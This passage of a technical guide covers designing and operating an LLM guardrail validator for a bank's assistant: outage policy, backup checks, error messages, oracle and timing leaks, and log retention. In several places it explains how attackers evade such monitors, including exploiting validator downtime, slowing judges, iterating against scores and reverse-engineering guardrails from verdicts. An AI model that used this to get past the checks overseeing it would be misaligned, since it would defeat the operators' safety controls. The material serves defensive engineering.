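The estimate of two harmful texts a day holds only if failures are unrelated to attacks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile content can greatly slow language-model judges, so choosing whether to fail open or closed is a security decision.

An attacker can also wait for an ordinary outage. If the month's 43 minutes of validator downtime come all at once, the bank handles 60,000 texts without a verdict. At the usual rate, about 60 of them are harmful. An attacker with 100 accounts could add 3,000 more harmful texts without exceeding the customers' hourly limits. The analysts' alert for repeated blocks would not go off, because the validator would not be blocking anything.

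The attacker's texts make failing closed worthwhile at a much lower level of damage per text. Suppose each refused harmless text costs the bank $1 in staff time. Without the attacker, failing closed for those 43 minutes costs about $60,000 and stops 60 harmful texts, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful text does more than about $1,000 of damage on average. With the attacker's 3,000 texts, it stops 3,060 harmful texts for the same cost, and the threshold falls to about $20. A rude reply probably costs the bank less than $20, but a fraudulent transfer usually costs far more.

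Failing closed has its own weakness, because an attacker can shut down the assistant by overloading the validator. The bank therefore needs to make failures rarer and shorter, as well as decide what to do when they happen.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Time limits

Every check needs a time limit, after which the caller stops waiting and treats the text as unchecked. Check Point's web firewall waits three seconds in total and then lets the request pass. LiteLLM's connectors wait 10 seconds for Palo Alto Networks and 30 for Gray Swan.

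Long limits are dangerous during an outage because waiting requests accumulate. At 23 texts a second, a 30-second limit leaves about 690 requests open at once, and a three-second limit leaves 69. A gateway that runs out of memory or connections stops serving every application, including those that don't need the validator.

Retries make the wait longer. LiteLLM's generic connector allows up to five, each with the full time limit, so a five-second limit can mean a 30-second wait. Retries also send more work to a validator that may already be overloaded. One retry is enough for the common case of a dropped connection.

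A time limit that is too short also leaves texts unchecked. If it cut off the slowest 1% of checks, 20,000 of the bank's texts would go unchecked every day, ten times as many as the 99.9% availability figure implies. The engineers should measure their own traffic and choose a limit that perhaps one harmless text in 10,000 exceeds, which would be about 200 a day. They should also limit how much the judge may write. A one-word answer, like that of Uber's judge, limits the delay but rules out written reasoning that might have improved the verdict.

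After several failures in a row, there is little point in waiting for the time limit on every text. At that point, Check Point's firewall enters what it calls "transparency mode" to protect the connection to the server behind it. If the bank's gateway did the same, a short series of failures could cause a longer gap in checking. The gateway should instead go straight to a backup check and retry the main validator every few seconds.

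#### Separate capacity for each customer

A rate limit counts messages, but some messages take much longer to check than others. The attacker's 100 accounts can cause 3,000 checks an hour. If each check took two minutes, they would keep 100 judge calls open on average, more than the 70 or so that the bank's whole midday traffic needs. A three-second time limit would reduce that average to 2.5.

These messages could still all arrive in the same minute, so the gateway should allow each customer only one open check at a time and make their other messages wait. It should also reserve part of the judge's capacity for each application, so that a flood of support chat messages can't stop checks on mortgage documents.

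Cloudflare applies the same idea to some of its own services. It runs independent copies for different groups of customers and updates the free customers' copy first, so a faulty change should reach only a small part of its traffic. Separate copies leave more capacity idle. If support needs 70 calls at noon and mortgages need 30 in the evening, a shared pool of about 80 might be enough for both, while separate pools need 100.

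#### A simpler backup check

When the judge fails, the gateway can use fixed rules or a small classifier on the bank's own machines. The backup must not depend on the same network connection, key or hosted model as the judge, or it will fail at the same time.

At the detection rates from GovTech's tests, the better of the two small classifiers would miss about 36 of the 60 harmful texts in a 43-minute outage, and the judge would miss about 8. With no check, all 60 would get through. The rates will differ for the bank's own texts, and an attacker who knows the backup is running can target its weaknesses.

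A verdict from the backup should therefore count for less. The signed record already has a field for the type of check, so the enforcement point in front of the payment system can refuse a transfer that only the backup has approved. The bank also has to maintain a second set of rules and rehearse switching to the backup.

Once the judge recovers, it can examine the texts that passed while it was down. If it can handle 70 texts a second and normal traffic uses 23 of those, it will work through a backlog of 60,000 in about 21 minutes. This review can't undo a disclosure, but the bank can use it to identify which customers to warn.

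#### Reduced functions

During an outage, the assistant can also offer only answers that staff wrote in advance, such as opening hours and how to report a lost card. Customers can choose these answers with buttons, and the assistant can direct them to the ordinary banking app for everything else. The prewritten answers don't need a validator because no model generates them.

If the model keeps running, the gateway can cut off its access to customer records and payments. A hostile message that passes the backup check can then still cause a bad answer, but it can't make the model disclose a balance or move money. Customers will find the assistant much less useful, and some will call instead. About half of the 60,000 texts in a 43-minute outage are customers' messages, so even if only one in 20 leads to a call, staff will have 1,500 extra calls.

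#### A rule for each action

The bank should choose between failing open and failing closed for each action rather than for the whole assistant, based on the harm the action could do and the harm of refusing it.

| Action | If there is no verdict from the judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question | Continue if the backup allows it | A wrong answer usually does little damage |
| Look up account details | Refuse and point to the banking app | The bank can't take back a disclosure |
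| Make a payment or change a phone number | Refuse | An attacker gains most here, and the loss may be permanent |
| Block a lost card | Continue after the customer confirms | Delay helps a thief, and staff can unblock the card |
| Report fraud | Send to a member of staff | A refusal could cost the customer their savings |

The enforcement point can apply these rules without interpreting any text, because it identifies each action by the name of the tool the agent calls. It refuses calls to any tool that isn't on the list, so developers have to classify new tools before customers can use them during an outage.

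Somebody has to keep the table up to date, because an action may become more dangerous when a developer extends the tool behind it. For example, looking up a branch's address is harmless until the same tool also returns the name of the customer's personal adviser. The policy owner should approve each entry, and changing one from "refuse" to "continue" should require a second person's approval, like any other change that weakens the policy.

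## Writing error messages that help developers without informing attackers

When the bank's gateway refuses a text, the customer wants to know what to do next, and the support application's developer wants to know whether the problem is in the request, the policy or the service. An attacker may also read the gateway's response, because anything the application receives can end up on a customer's screen.

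MITRE's *CWE-209*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises programmers to limit error messages to the minimal details useful to the intended reader, but not to make them so cryptic that they confuse users. The bank has to do both, and how much it can safely disclose depends on what went wrong.

### Five kinds of response

The codes in this table are HTTP status codes, the numbers web programs use to report the outcome of a request.

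| Response | Code | What the developer needs | What the message should leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed request | 400 | The faulty field and the permitted value or size | Internal function names, software versions |
| Refused credentials | 401 or 403 | Whether the caller failed to prove its identity or lacks a permission | The rejected key, the names of other callers |
| Policy block | 422 | That sending the same text again won't help | The rule, the score, the threshold, the matched text |
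| Validator failure | 503 | That the text is unchecked, and when to try again | The judge's provider, the remaining quota |
| Internal fault | 500 | A reference number to give to support staff | File paths, database queries, keys |

**Malformed requests** are the easiest errors to explain safely, because the developer wrote the request and the rules for its format are usually public. Cisco's *API Error Messages* lists the errors of the company's validator, AI Defense. A developer who reads "last message in input list cannot be empty" knows exactly what to fix. Other errors contain the name of an internal function, `buildOpenAIResponseFromMessages`, or show that the service uses gRPC, a system for calls between programs. The function's name is useless to developers outside Cisco, and an attacker who knows which software a service uses can look up its published flaws. These details do little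 harm, but they are easy to leave out.

When the gateway **refuses a credential**, it should give the same answer whether the key never existed or has been revoked. Otherwise, someone guessing keys would learn which guesses had once been real. The gateway also shouldn't repeat the rejected key in the message or the log, because a developer may have mistakenly sent a valid key for another system. Similarly, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists passwords mistakenly typed into the username field among the secrets that errors can expose.

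**Policy blocks** have no standard HTTP status code. Microsoft's Azure and LiteLLM's Model Armor connector return 400, the usual code for a malformed request, so a program that treats every 400 as a formatting mistake may keep reformatting and resending blocked text. WSO2's gateway returns 422 for a block, according to the vendor's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, and the bank should do the same. The message should never quote the text that triggered the block. If the model's answer contained another customer's card number, quoting the match would disclose the number the validator had just withheld.

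**Validator failures** must look different from blocks, because after a failure the text is unchecked and a retry may succeed. NeuralTrust's connector for LiteLLM returns 400 for a block. If it can't get a verdict and the operator has chosen to fail closed, it returns 503 with the message "TrustGuard unavailable", which tells the developer enough. But the connector logs the reason for the failure only when it fails open, so when it fails closed, staff can't tell an expired key from a timeout. The bank should log the reason in both cases.

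**Internal faults** are unexpected errors in the program. The developer shouldn't retry automatically, since the same text will probably cause the same fault. An attacker who learns that a particular text crashes the validator may have found an exploitable flaw. The application should show customers the same "temporarily unavailable" message for internal faults and validator failures, and record which one occurred only in the logs.

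The gateway should verify credentials before it reads the rest of a request. A caller without valid credentials then gets the same refusal whatever else is wrong, and can't use the more detailed errors to explore the service.

### How harmless errors became an oracle

Cryptographers discovered in the 1990s that an attacker can recover protected data by combining many answers that each look harmless, as these responses do.

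When using RSA, a widely used encryption method, the sender puts the data in a standard format before encrypting it, and the receiver checks that format after decrypting. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) showed that an attacker needs only a server that reveals whether any encrypted block the attacker sends decrypts to the right format. With enough of these one-bit answers, the attacker can perform an operation that normally requires the server's private key, such as decrypting a recorded message. This method became known as the million message attack.

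Four years later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* described a similar weakness in a common way of using ciphers that encrypt data in fixed-size blocks. If a message doesn't fill its last block, the sender adds padding. If the block is three bytes short, for example, the sender adds three bytes that each contain the number 3. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the padding.

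An attacker who intercepts such a message can't read it, but can send the receiver altered versions and observe whether it rejects the padding. Each answer narrows down the value of one hidden byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding it takes 128 attempts on average. For a block of eight bytes, the total is:

8 × 128 = 1,024 answers

The receiver reports only "valid padding" or "invalid padding", and neither answer contains any part of the message. But after about a thousand answers the attacker can read the block, which makes the receiver an oracle.

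The damage depended on how each system handled errors. TLS 1.0 used separate errors for bad padding and failed authenticity checks, but bad padding also ended the session, which left the attacker with a single guess and made the attack impractical. A related system for mobile phones sent its padding warnings unencrypted and usually kept the session open, because starting a new one was slow on the phones of the time. In IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, the receiver discards a badly padded message without replying, but Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could detect the lack of activity.

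Vaudenay's remedy was to check the authenticity of the whole message before looking at the padding. The receiver then rejects every altered message at the first check, so the attacker learns nothing about the padding. A validator can't fully copy this remedy. It can reject unknown callers, but it has to check texts from untrusted customers, and every verdict reveals something to them. The bank can only limit how much each verdict reveals and how many verdicts each customer gets.

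### Counting what an answer reveals

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

| What the caller receives | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or block | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four categories, each at one of four levels | 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 | 8 bits |
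| One score from 0.000 to 1.000 | 1,001 | About 10 bits |

If the validator blocks 0.6% of ordinary traffic, the average verdict carries only about 0.05 bits, well below the maximum of one bit, because the answer is nearly always "allow". An attacker can get closer to one bit per verdict by sending texts that are about as likely to be blocked as allowed.

An attacker can learn more within the same rate limit if messages are more detailed. Under the bank's limits, an attacker with 100 accounts gets 3,000 answers an hour. Those answers carry at most 3,000 bits if they are plain verdicts, 24,000 if they include the four levels, and about 30,000 if each contains a score. Withholding the levels therefore restricts an attacker as much as cutting the rate limit to an eighth, without slowing down any customer.

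The count still understates the risk of returning scores. A score shows an attacker whether each reworded text has come closer to passing, while a plain verdict changes only when one passes.

An attacker who collects enough plain verdicts can still approximate the validator's rules. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, did this for the guardrails of three commercial AI systems, using only the systems' answers and spending less than $85 in fees.

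#### Timing

Error messages with identical wording can still arrive at different times. An older version of SSL, the predecessor of TLS, gave the same error for bad padding and failed authenticity, but Vaudenay considered it debatable whether an attacker could still tell them apart. In 2003, an advisory from the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, addressed attacks that used timing to distinguish the two errors. In *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, a mailing-list discussion of that advisory, Ramzan (2003) recommended careful error handling and careful timing of replies.

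Response times vary much more in the bank's validator, because a fixed rule returns a result far sooner than a judge does. A customer who gets an instant refusal can guess that a fixed rule matched and that different wording might avoid it.

The gateway can hide this by sending every refusal of a question the same length of time after the question arrives. If it allows three seconds for all the checks, it can hold each refusal until the three seconds are up. This adds little load, because at 12,000 blocks a day the gateway would hold fewer than one refusal at a time on average. A random delay would be less effective, because an attacker can send the same text repeatedly and average out the delays.

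A fixed delay doesn't hide whether the validator blocked the question or the answer. The model may need many seconds to write an answer, and few customers would wait that long for every refusal. The bank can probably tolerate this leak, since an attacker learns only that the question passed.

### Most blocked texts are innocent

So far the argument favours saying as little as possible, but an attacker isn't the typical reader of a block message. Suppose the bank's validator catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day it produces:

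- 0.90 × 2,000 = 1,800 correct blocks
- 0.005 × 1,998,000 = 9,990 mistaken blocks

Of the 11,790 blocked texts, 9,990 (about 85%) are harmless. The validator correctly passes 99.5% of harmless texts, but there are 999 of those for every harmful one, so the 0.5% it blocks by mistake outnumber the harmful texts it catches. To bring the harmless share of blocked texts down to half, the bank would have to cut false alarms to 0.09% of harmless texts while still catching as many harmful ones.

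The assumed rates are also optimistic. GovTech measured a detection rate of 87% and a false-positive rate of 3.9% for its judge. At those rates, about 98% of the texts the bank blocked would be innocent, although the bank's own traffic would give different figures.

A vague error message mostly inconveniences honest users and the developers trying to help them. In June 2026, a developer of a quotation system for industrial safety equipment found that Azure had blocked an ordinary request for a gas detection tube. *Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026), a post on a Microsoft forum, reports that the error marked one category, related to physical harm, as filtered at medium severity and all the others as safe or not detected. The developer concluded that the filter had probably reacted to a chemical term in the product's name. Because Azure's default threshold is medium, the severity rating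 also showed that a higher threshold for that category would have let the request through. If the error had said only "request blocked", the developer would have had to test one word after another, much as an attacker does.

Amazon has faced the same problem with access permissions. Any of several policies may cause AWS to refuse an action, and for years the error message didn't identify which one, so staff had to review every policy of the relevant type. AWS (2026) announced in January that its messages would include the identifier of the policy responsible. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* describes two limits. The identifier appears only if the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy, and the message never includes the policy's contents. Someone who sees the identifier therefore learns little more than the policy's name unless they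 have permission to read the policy, in which case they can open it immediately.

### What the bank can publish

Security engineers generally favour open design, in which a system should remain secure even if attackers know how it works. Only a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a key, needs protection. By this principle, the bank should publish its policy. Customers could then see what the assistant won't discuss, and outside critics could point out bad rules.

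Microsoft publishes the default threshold for each category, along with definitions and example texts for every severity level, so anyone can read the definitions and object to them. For example, violence in fiction counts as low severity if the author doesn't glorify it, so it passes the default threshold.

The thresholds would be hard to hide anyway. Four categories with three possible thresholds each give only 81 combinations, so seven well-chosen yes/no answers could in principle identify the right one. Azure's results can reveal a threshold more directly, because they include each category's severity and whether the filter acted. If a text rated medium gets through, the threshold for that category must be high.

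How a classifier or judge rates a particular sentence depends on millions or billions of parameters, so knowing the definition of "medium" isn't enough to predict the rating. Each score reveals a little more about how the classifier or judge behaves, so the bank should publish the categories and definitions but not the scores.

Lists of phrases and patterns should stay private as well. A fraudster who could read that the bank blocks "safe account" would quickly switch to other words. Keeping a list private is weaker protection than a secret key, because people will discover some phrases by being blocked, and the bank has to assume any list will eventually leak. But an attacker who can't read the list has to guess, and repeated wrong guesses alert an analyst.

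### What products reveal when they block

Vendors disagree widely about how much to disclose. The table gives the most information that one reply about a blocked text could carry.

| Product | What the caller receives | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor, through LiteLLM with default settings | A statement that Model Armor blocked the content | 1 bit |
| Model Armor, built into Google's Gemini platform | The filters that matched | About 7 bits with seven filters |
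| Azure | A severity for each of four categories, and several true/false results | 8 bits, plus 1 for each true/false result |
| WSO2, with "Show Assessment" on | Scores from 0 to 7 in four categories | 12 bits |
| Flowable's connector for LLM Guard | The name and exact score of each scanner above 0.5 | About 9 bits for each scanner, at three decimals |

Google's sample message starts with "Blocked by Floor Setting" and lists harassment, dangerous content, and the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks. A developer can see from the opening words that the block came from the project's floor settings and not from a template. An attacker would learn from the list that the text triggered both the content filters and the injection filter, and so which parts to rework. Operators can write their own message instead. Google Cloud's *Get started with Apigee Model Armor policies*, written for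 Google's API gateway, shows template settings for a custom error code and message, with separate ones for prompts and responses.

Azure can also return severities for texts it allows. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, operators can enable these annotations even for levels they have chosen not to block. The annotations help operators adjust thresholds, but an application that forwards Azure's complete reply to the customer's browser discloses up to 8 bits of information with every message, without triggering the alert for repeated blocks.

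WSO2's gateway, which calls Microsoft's content service, leaves category scores out of its replies unless the operator turns on "Show Assessment". Flowable, which makes software for automating business processes, includes scores in its sample connector for LLM Guard, an open-source validator. If the validator returns an unexpected error code, the connector also copies the full reply body into its error message. The connector's author can't know what that body will contain, and after a crash it could be a file path, a database query or the text of the request.

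LiteLLM's connector for Model Armor takes the opposite approach. Its `sanitize_error_detail` setting, on by default, keeps Google's raw response out of the caller's error, the debug logs and the performance traces. The connector still gives details that are safe to share. If an attachment is too large, the message reads "attachment of 5242880 bytes exceeds Model Armor's 4194304 byte scan limit". The limit is public, and the customer can send a smaller file.

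One setting controls all three places, so an operator who turns it off to help the analysts also sends the raw response to callers. It is better to leave the setting on and collect the details on Google's side. For the version of Model Armor built into the Gemini platform, Google Cloud requires operators to enable its Cloud Logging service before they can see the results.

Whichever product the bank chooses, its gateway should write its own replies instead of forwarding the vendor's. That way the bank can change vendors without changing what customers see.

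### One block in three versions

Under SI-11, NIST's control on error handling, error messages should give people what they need to correct a problem without revealing anything exploitable, and only designated people or roles should see them. The bank can meet both requirements by writing three versions of each event's description and linking them with a random reference number that lets authorised staff find the full record.

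Suppose the fraud team's "safe account" rule wrongly blocks a customer who asks whether a suspicious caller was really from the bank.

#### For the customer

> I can't answer that message. If someone has asked you to move money, don't send it. Call the number on the back of your card. If you want us to look into this message, quote 7KQ4-M2XD-9RTV.

The warning gives the customer the most important advice for this case. The application shows it after every block, so a fraudster who triggers the same rule learns nothing from it.

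The bank should make one exception and show a crisis line to a customer who writes about suicide, even though the separate message reveals which kind of rule matched. Having three possible outcomes instead of two raises the most an answer can reveal from 1 bit to 1.6 bits. Getting help to someone in danger justifies that small increase.

#### For the developer

The application receives a structured message that its developer can find in the application's log. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, in *RFC 9457*, define a standard format for such messages:

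```
{
  "type": "tag:bank.example,2026:policy-block",
  "title": "The policy does not allow this text.",
  "status": 422,
  "detail": "Do not resend. Show the standard block message.",
  "instance": "/events/7KQ4-M2XD-9RTV",
  "stage": "question"
}
```

The `type` field identifies the kind of problem, and programs should base their decisions on it. The `title` field describes that kind of problem in words and stays the same each time. The `detail` field should help the developer correct the particular problem. Programs shouldn't interpret it, so the bank can reword it without breaking any application. The `instance` field identifies the single event and may be meaningful only to the service that issued it. Nottingham and colleagues stress that the format is not a debugging tool and warn against exposing a stack dump, which lists the functions that were running when a program failed.

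The bank has added the `stage` field, which the standard permits, to show whether the validator blocked the question or the answer. The developer needs to know this because a blocked answer may call for better instructions to the model. Hiding the stage would gain little, since the delay usually reveals it.

The message contains no category, rule or score. To find the cause, the developer writes a similar question with invented details and sends it to the test copy of the validator, which shows developers detailed results. This takes a few minutes longer than reading the category in the error, which the developer of the quotation system could do, but the bank doesn't have to rely on every application to hide the category.

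#### For the analyst

```
reference:       7KQ4-M2XD-9RTV
time:            2026-12-04 20:12:41
application:     support-assistant
customer:        c-58f1e07b (random identifier)
stage:           question
policy version:  212
result:          block
matched rule:    fraud-017, phrase "safe account"
judge:           allow
time to verdict: 1.6 seconds
```

The analyst can see that a fixed rule and the judge disagreed, which suggests a mistaken block. The validator has time to run the judge even after a rule has matched, because the gateway holds the refusal for three seconds anyway. If the analyst finds hundreds of similar disagreements since version 212 took effect, the policy owner can restore version 211. The customer's words aren't in this summary, and the bank should store them separately with stricter access controls.

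#### The reference number

The number has to be random. If the bank numbered its blocks in sequence, a customer who was blocked twice could subtract one number from the other and learn how many blocks came between them. Twelve characters from a set of 32 give 2⁶⁰ combinations. At 11,790 blocks a day, the bank would use about 4.3 million of them in a year, so a random guess would have about a 1 in 270 billion chance of matching one.

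Even so, knowing the number must not be enough to open the record, because customers will post screenshots that show it. When a customer calls, call-centre staff should help with the original question and pass the number to an analyst. If staff could see the matched phrase, a persuasive fraudster could get them to reveal which words to avoid.

For some refused actions, AWS instead returns an error with the details in an encoded string, such as who made the request and whether a policy explicitly forbade it or merely failed to permit it. AWS's *decode_authorization_message* explains that these details may include privileged information that the person who made the request shouldn't see. Only someone with a specific permission can have AWS decode the string. A sample refusal published by AWS contains a readable sentence that names the refused action and more than 200 characters of encoded text.

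Unlike a reference number, an encoded string carries the details in the message itself, so staff don't have to find them in a log. But the bank couldn't delete details already sent to thousands of customers' phones, and anyone who later obtained the means to decode them could read them all. AWS's strings describe permissions, whereas the bank's records concern what customers wrote. A reference number is better for the bank because it carries no content.

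#### Fixed messages and the logs behind them

The gateway should choose its messages from a short prewritten list and add only the reference number and, for malformed requests, the faulty field or size. It should never forward error text from other components. NIST notes that error messages can serve as a covert channel, a hidden way to send information out of a system. A malicious custom check could put a customer's text in its error message, and a gateway that forwarded the message would deliver that text to the attacker. If the check can only affect which of five fixed messages the gateway sends, it can leak at most about 2.3 bits per request.

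Details moved from error messages to logs can still leak. MITRE advises programmers to consider what would happen if attackers could view the logs, and never to save passwords in them. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the logging flaw that custom checks could trigger could expose callers' keys in the spending logs that administrators see and in performance traces open to anyone with access to the monitoring system. Callers saw nothing unusual. LiteLLM told affected users to upgrade to version 1.82.3, replace any keys that might have appeared, and restrict access to both the logs and the traces. The bank's validator should build the analyst's record from a fixed list of fields, as the gateway does with its messages, so that a new kind of secret in the request doesn't end up in the log by default.

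## Storing and protecting the content the validator sees

An analyst investigating a mistaken block usually needs to read what the customer wrote, so the bank has to keep some of the text its reference numbers refer to. A validator that kept everything for 30 days would hold 60 million questions and answers. Keeping only the blocked texts would cut this to about 354,000, but the smaller collection might well be more useful to a thief. A rule that blocks texts containing card numbers produces a log of card numbers. Other rules collect threats, messages about suicide, and passwords that customers pasted by mistake. The blocked texts also include attackers' attempts, some of which nearly worked.

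### Where copies arise

The content a validator sees is usually also stored outside the validator's database. Kong's *Log blocked request and response content* describes an option that writes the raw text of blocked questions and answers to the gateway's logs, and a logging plugin can then send those logs to another server. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes a request header that turns on a trace showing what the guardrail blocked and why. An application that logs Bedrock's whole reply would log the trace too.

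Analytics tools copy text in bulk. For example, the connector described in Elastic's *Amazon Bedrock* collects the inputs and outputs of every Bedrock call in an account. People also make copies when they paste blocked messages into review tickets. Text used for training may last longest, because it stays in the training file, and sometimes partly in the trained model, after the log entry is gone.

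Leaving names out of one log doesn't help much if another log has them. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* explains how to trace a Model Armor log entry to the user's identity.

The bank can look for forgotten copies by sending an invented sentence through the production system and searching every log, dashboard and ticket for it the next day. It should search again after the sentence's retention period ends.

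### What the vendors keep

#### Google

Model Armor logs the text it checks only if an operator turns logging on. According to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*, the entries contain the prompt, the response and the results of the checks. They go into the customer's Google Cloud logs, so the customer decides which of its staff can read them. The page gives no retention period and doesn't cover access by Google's staff. The bank should set the retention period itself and ask Google in writing about its staff's access.

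In the version of Model Armor built into the Gemini platform, one setting turns on logging for both the results and the texts, so the bank can't log one without the other. If the bank calls Model Armor directly, it receives the results in the reply, so it can leave Google's logging off and keep its own, shorter record.

#### Amazon

Bedrock's invocation log is off by default. Once turned on, it collects full requests and responses in the customer's account until someone deletes the logging configuration, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, so the bank should set the stored logs to expire. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that all blocked content appears in this log as plain text, and suggests turning the log off if that is a problem. The cloud-security company Prowler points out that the log contains the original card number even when masking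 is on.

AWS also keeps some traffic to detect misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the rules, which depend on the model and can vary by region. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. These rules cover calls to models, so they would also apply to a judge that the bank runs on Bedrock. The OpenAI rule exempts four open-weight models, including two built to judge text against a policy.

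Customers can set Bedrock to keep nothing, and it then rejects calls to any model that requires retention. But AWS's *Data retention* explains that the setting covers only one region, and that unconfigured regions use each model's default. The bank should apply the setting in every region and stop its other accounts from changing it.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI says its moderation endpoint, which sorts text into categories of harm, keeps no customer content. If the bank used one of OpenAI's general models as a judge, OpenAI would by default keep the texts in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if required by law or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI as limiting access to stored business data to authorised employees and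 specialised contractors. Employees may access it for reasons that include investigating abuse.

Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this option for particular models after written notice, and one of the replacement arrangements allows its staff to read flagged content.

#### Microsoft

Besides running Azure's filter, Microsoft monitors use of its OpenAI models for violations of its terms. The filter's documentation doesn't cover how long Microsoft keeps a blocked text or who may review it, and refers readers to a separate privacy document for how Microsoft processes the data. The bank should settle both points before it sends any customer's message.

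#### Hosted or self-hosted

A self-hosted validator creates no copies at a vendor, and the bank doesn't have to follow changes in a vendor's terms, which can come abruptly. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in June 2026 the company began to require that it keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing.

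Self-hosting protects the content better if a bank has the staff to secure the text and delete it on time. But a self-hosted validator that keeps debug logs indefinitely is worse than OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which retains no content that could be stolen later.

### The record, field by field

Each field in the analyst's record can have its own retention period. The periods below are a starting point, and the law on payment records may require longer ones.

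| Field | Stored for | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number | Blocked and unchecked texts | Analyst, policy owner | 1 year |
| Time, application and stage | Every text | Analyst, policy owner | 1 year |
| Policy version and verdict | Every text | Analyst, policy owner | 1 year |
| Customer's random identifier | Every text | Analyst | 90 days |
| Matched rule and judge's result | Blocked texts | Analyst, policy owner | 90 days |
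| Keyed hash of the text | Every text | Nobody directly, but an analyst can search for a match | 90 days |
| Redacted excerpt | Blocked texts | Analyst, policy owner | 30 days |
| Full text | Blocked texts | Analyst, with a recorded reason | 30 days |
| Full text | All other texts | Programs only | 24 hours |

The fields kept for a year contain nothing the customer wrote, but they show which policy applied on a given day and how often it blocked content. The "matched rule" field should contain the rule's number and never the matching text, because a rule that detects card numbers would otherwise store them there.

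If the bank also uses a vendor's log, it needs a way to match the vendor's entries to its own. Google Cloud lets callers attach their own identifier to each Model Armor request, so the bank can put the same random value in both logs. The identifier shouldn't be an account number or an email address. AWS's *Data protection* similarly warns against putting such information in tags and name fields, because their contents may end up in billing or diagnostic logs.

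For the customer whose question the "safe account" rule blocked, the redacted excerpt might read:

> A man from your fraud team, [NAME], told me to move my savings to a safe account and call [PHONE 9c41e07b]. Is he really from the bank?

The same phone number always gets the same code after "PHONE". If 40 customers report calls from one fraudster, the analyst sees the same code 40 times and can investigate without reading anyone's phone number. How safe this is depends on how the bank computes the code.

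### Why a plain hash is not enough

A hash function can't run backwards, so a hash may look like a safe replacement for a phone number. But a thief doesn't need to run it backwards. A ten-digit phone number has at most 10¹⁰ possible values, and the thief can try them all:

1. Take the first possible number, 000-000-0000, and compute its hash.
2. Compare the result with every hash in the stolen log, and write down the number if one matches.
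3. Repeat with the next number, up to 999-999-9999.

A single modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At one billion, the calculation takes

10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds

and reveals every phone number in the log. Adding a different random value to each number before hashing, known as a salt, only slows this down. The bank has to store the salt to be able to use the hash again, so a thief who copies both needs ten seconds per number instead of ten seconds for all of them. Salting also gives the same phone number a different code each time, so the analyst could no longer see the 40 matching reports.

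A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, usually by a standard method called HMAC. The same number still gives the same code, but a thief without the key can't compute the code for any guess. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

The protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret, so a separate service should hold it and compute the hashes on request. An intruder in the validator could still ask this service to hash guesses. If it answers 100 requests a second, trying all 10¹⁰ numbers would take about three years, but a shortlist of 10,000 would take less than two minutes. The service should alert an analyst to unusual numbers of requests. The bank can also change the key every three months and destroy each old key once the hashes made with it have expired. Any copies of those hashes left in backups are then useless, although analysts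 can't match hashes made with different keys.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to hash a username or email address before sending it to OpenAI as a user's identifier. If the hash is plain, anyone who sees the identifiers could hash a list of email addresses and look for matches. The random identifiers the bank already uses for customers don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on the customer's details.

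Signed verdicts on transfers contain a plain hash too. The enforcement point needs it for only 30 seconds, but a copy in a log could last for years. Suppose a thief knows the line's format and the customer's account number, but not the amount (below $10,000) or the other account number (eight digits). There are 10⁶ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁴ possible lines, and the same graphics card could try them all in about 28 hours. The long-term record should therefore contain only the keyed hash. If a customer disputes the transfer, the bank can recompute that hash from the payment system's copy of the line.

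### What redaction misses

Programs that find personal details make mistakes, and AWS describes its filter as probabilistic. The filter also does not detect details that a model writes into the arguments of a tool call, which could include account numbers at the bank. If half of the 11,790 texts blocked each day contained one personal detail and the redaction program found 98% of them, about 118 details a day would remain readable.

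Redaction can also miss identifying details that don't fit the program's categories. A redaction model released by OpenAI looks for eight kinds of detail: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Even if it removed all of these from a message about a divorce and a failed restaurant, a neighbour might still recognise the writer. Redacted excerpts therefore also need access controls and an expiry date.

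The bank may have to do the redaction itself. According to Google Cloud, the version of Model Armor built into Google's Gemini platform can mask details internally but doesn't return the masked text.

### Deleting early and still being able to investigate

Once the bank deletes a text, nobody can steal it or demand it in court. But a court could suspend the bank's deletion schedule. After The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their text.

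But some attacks can be detected only by comparing many texts. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one will work. Hashes can't link these texts, because each variation has a different hash.

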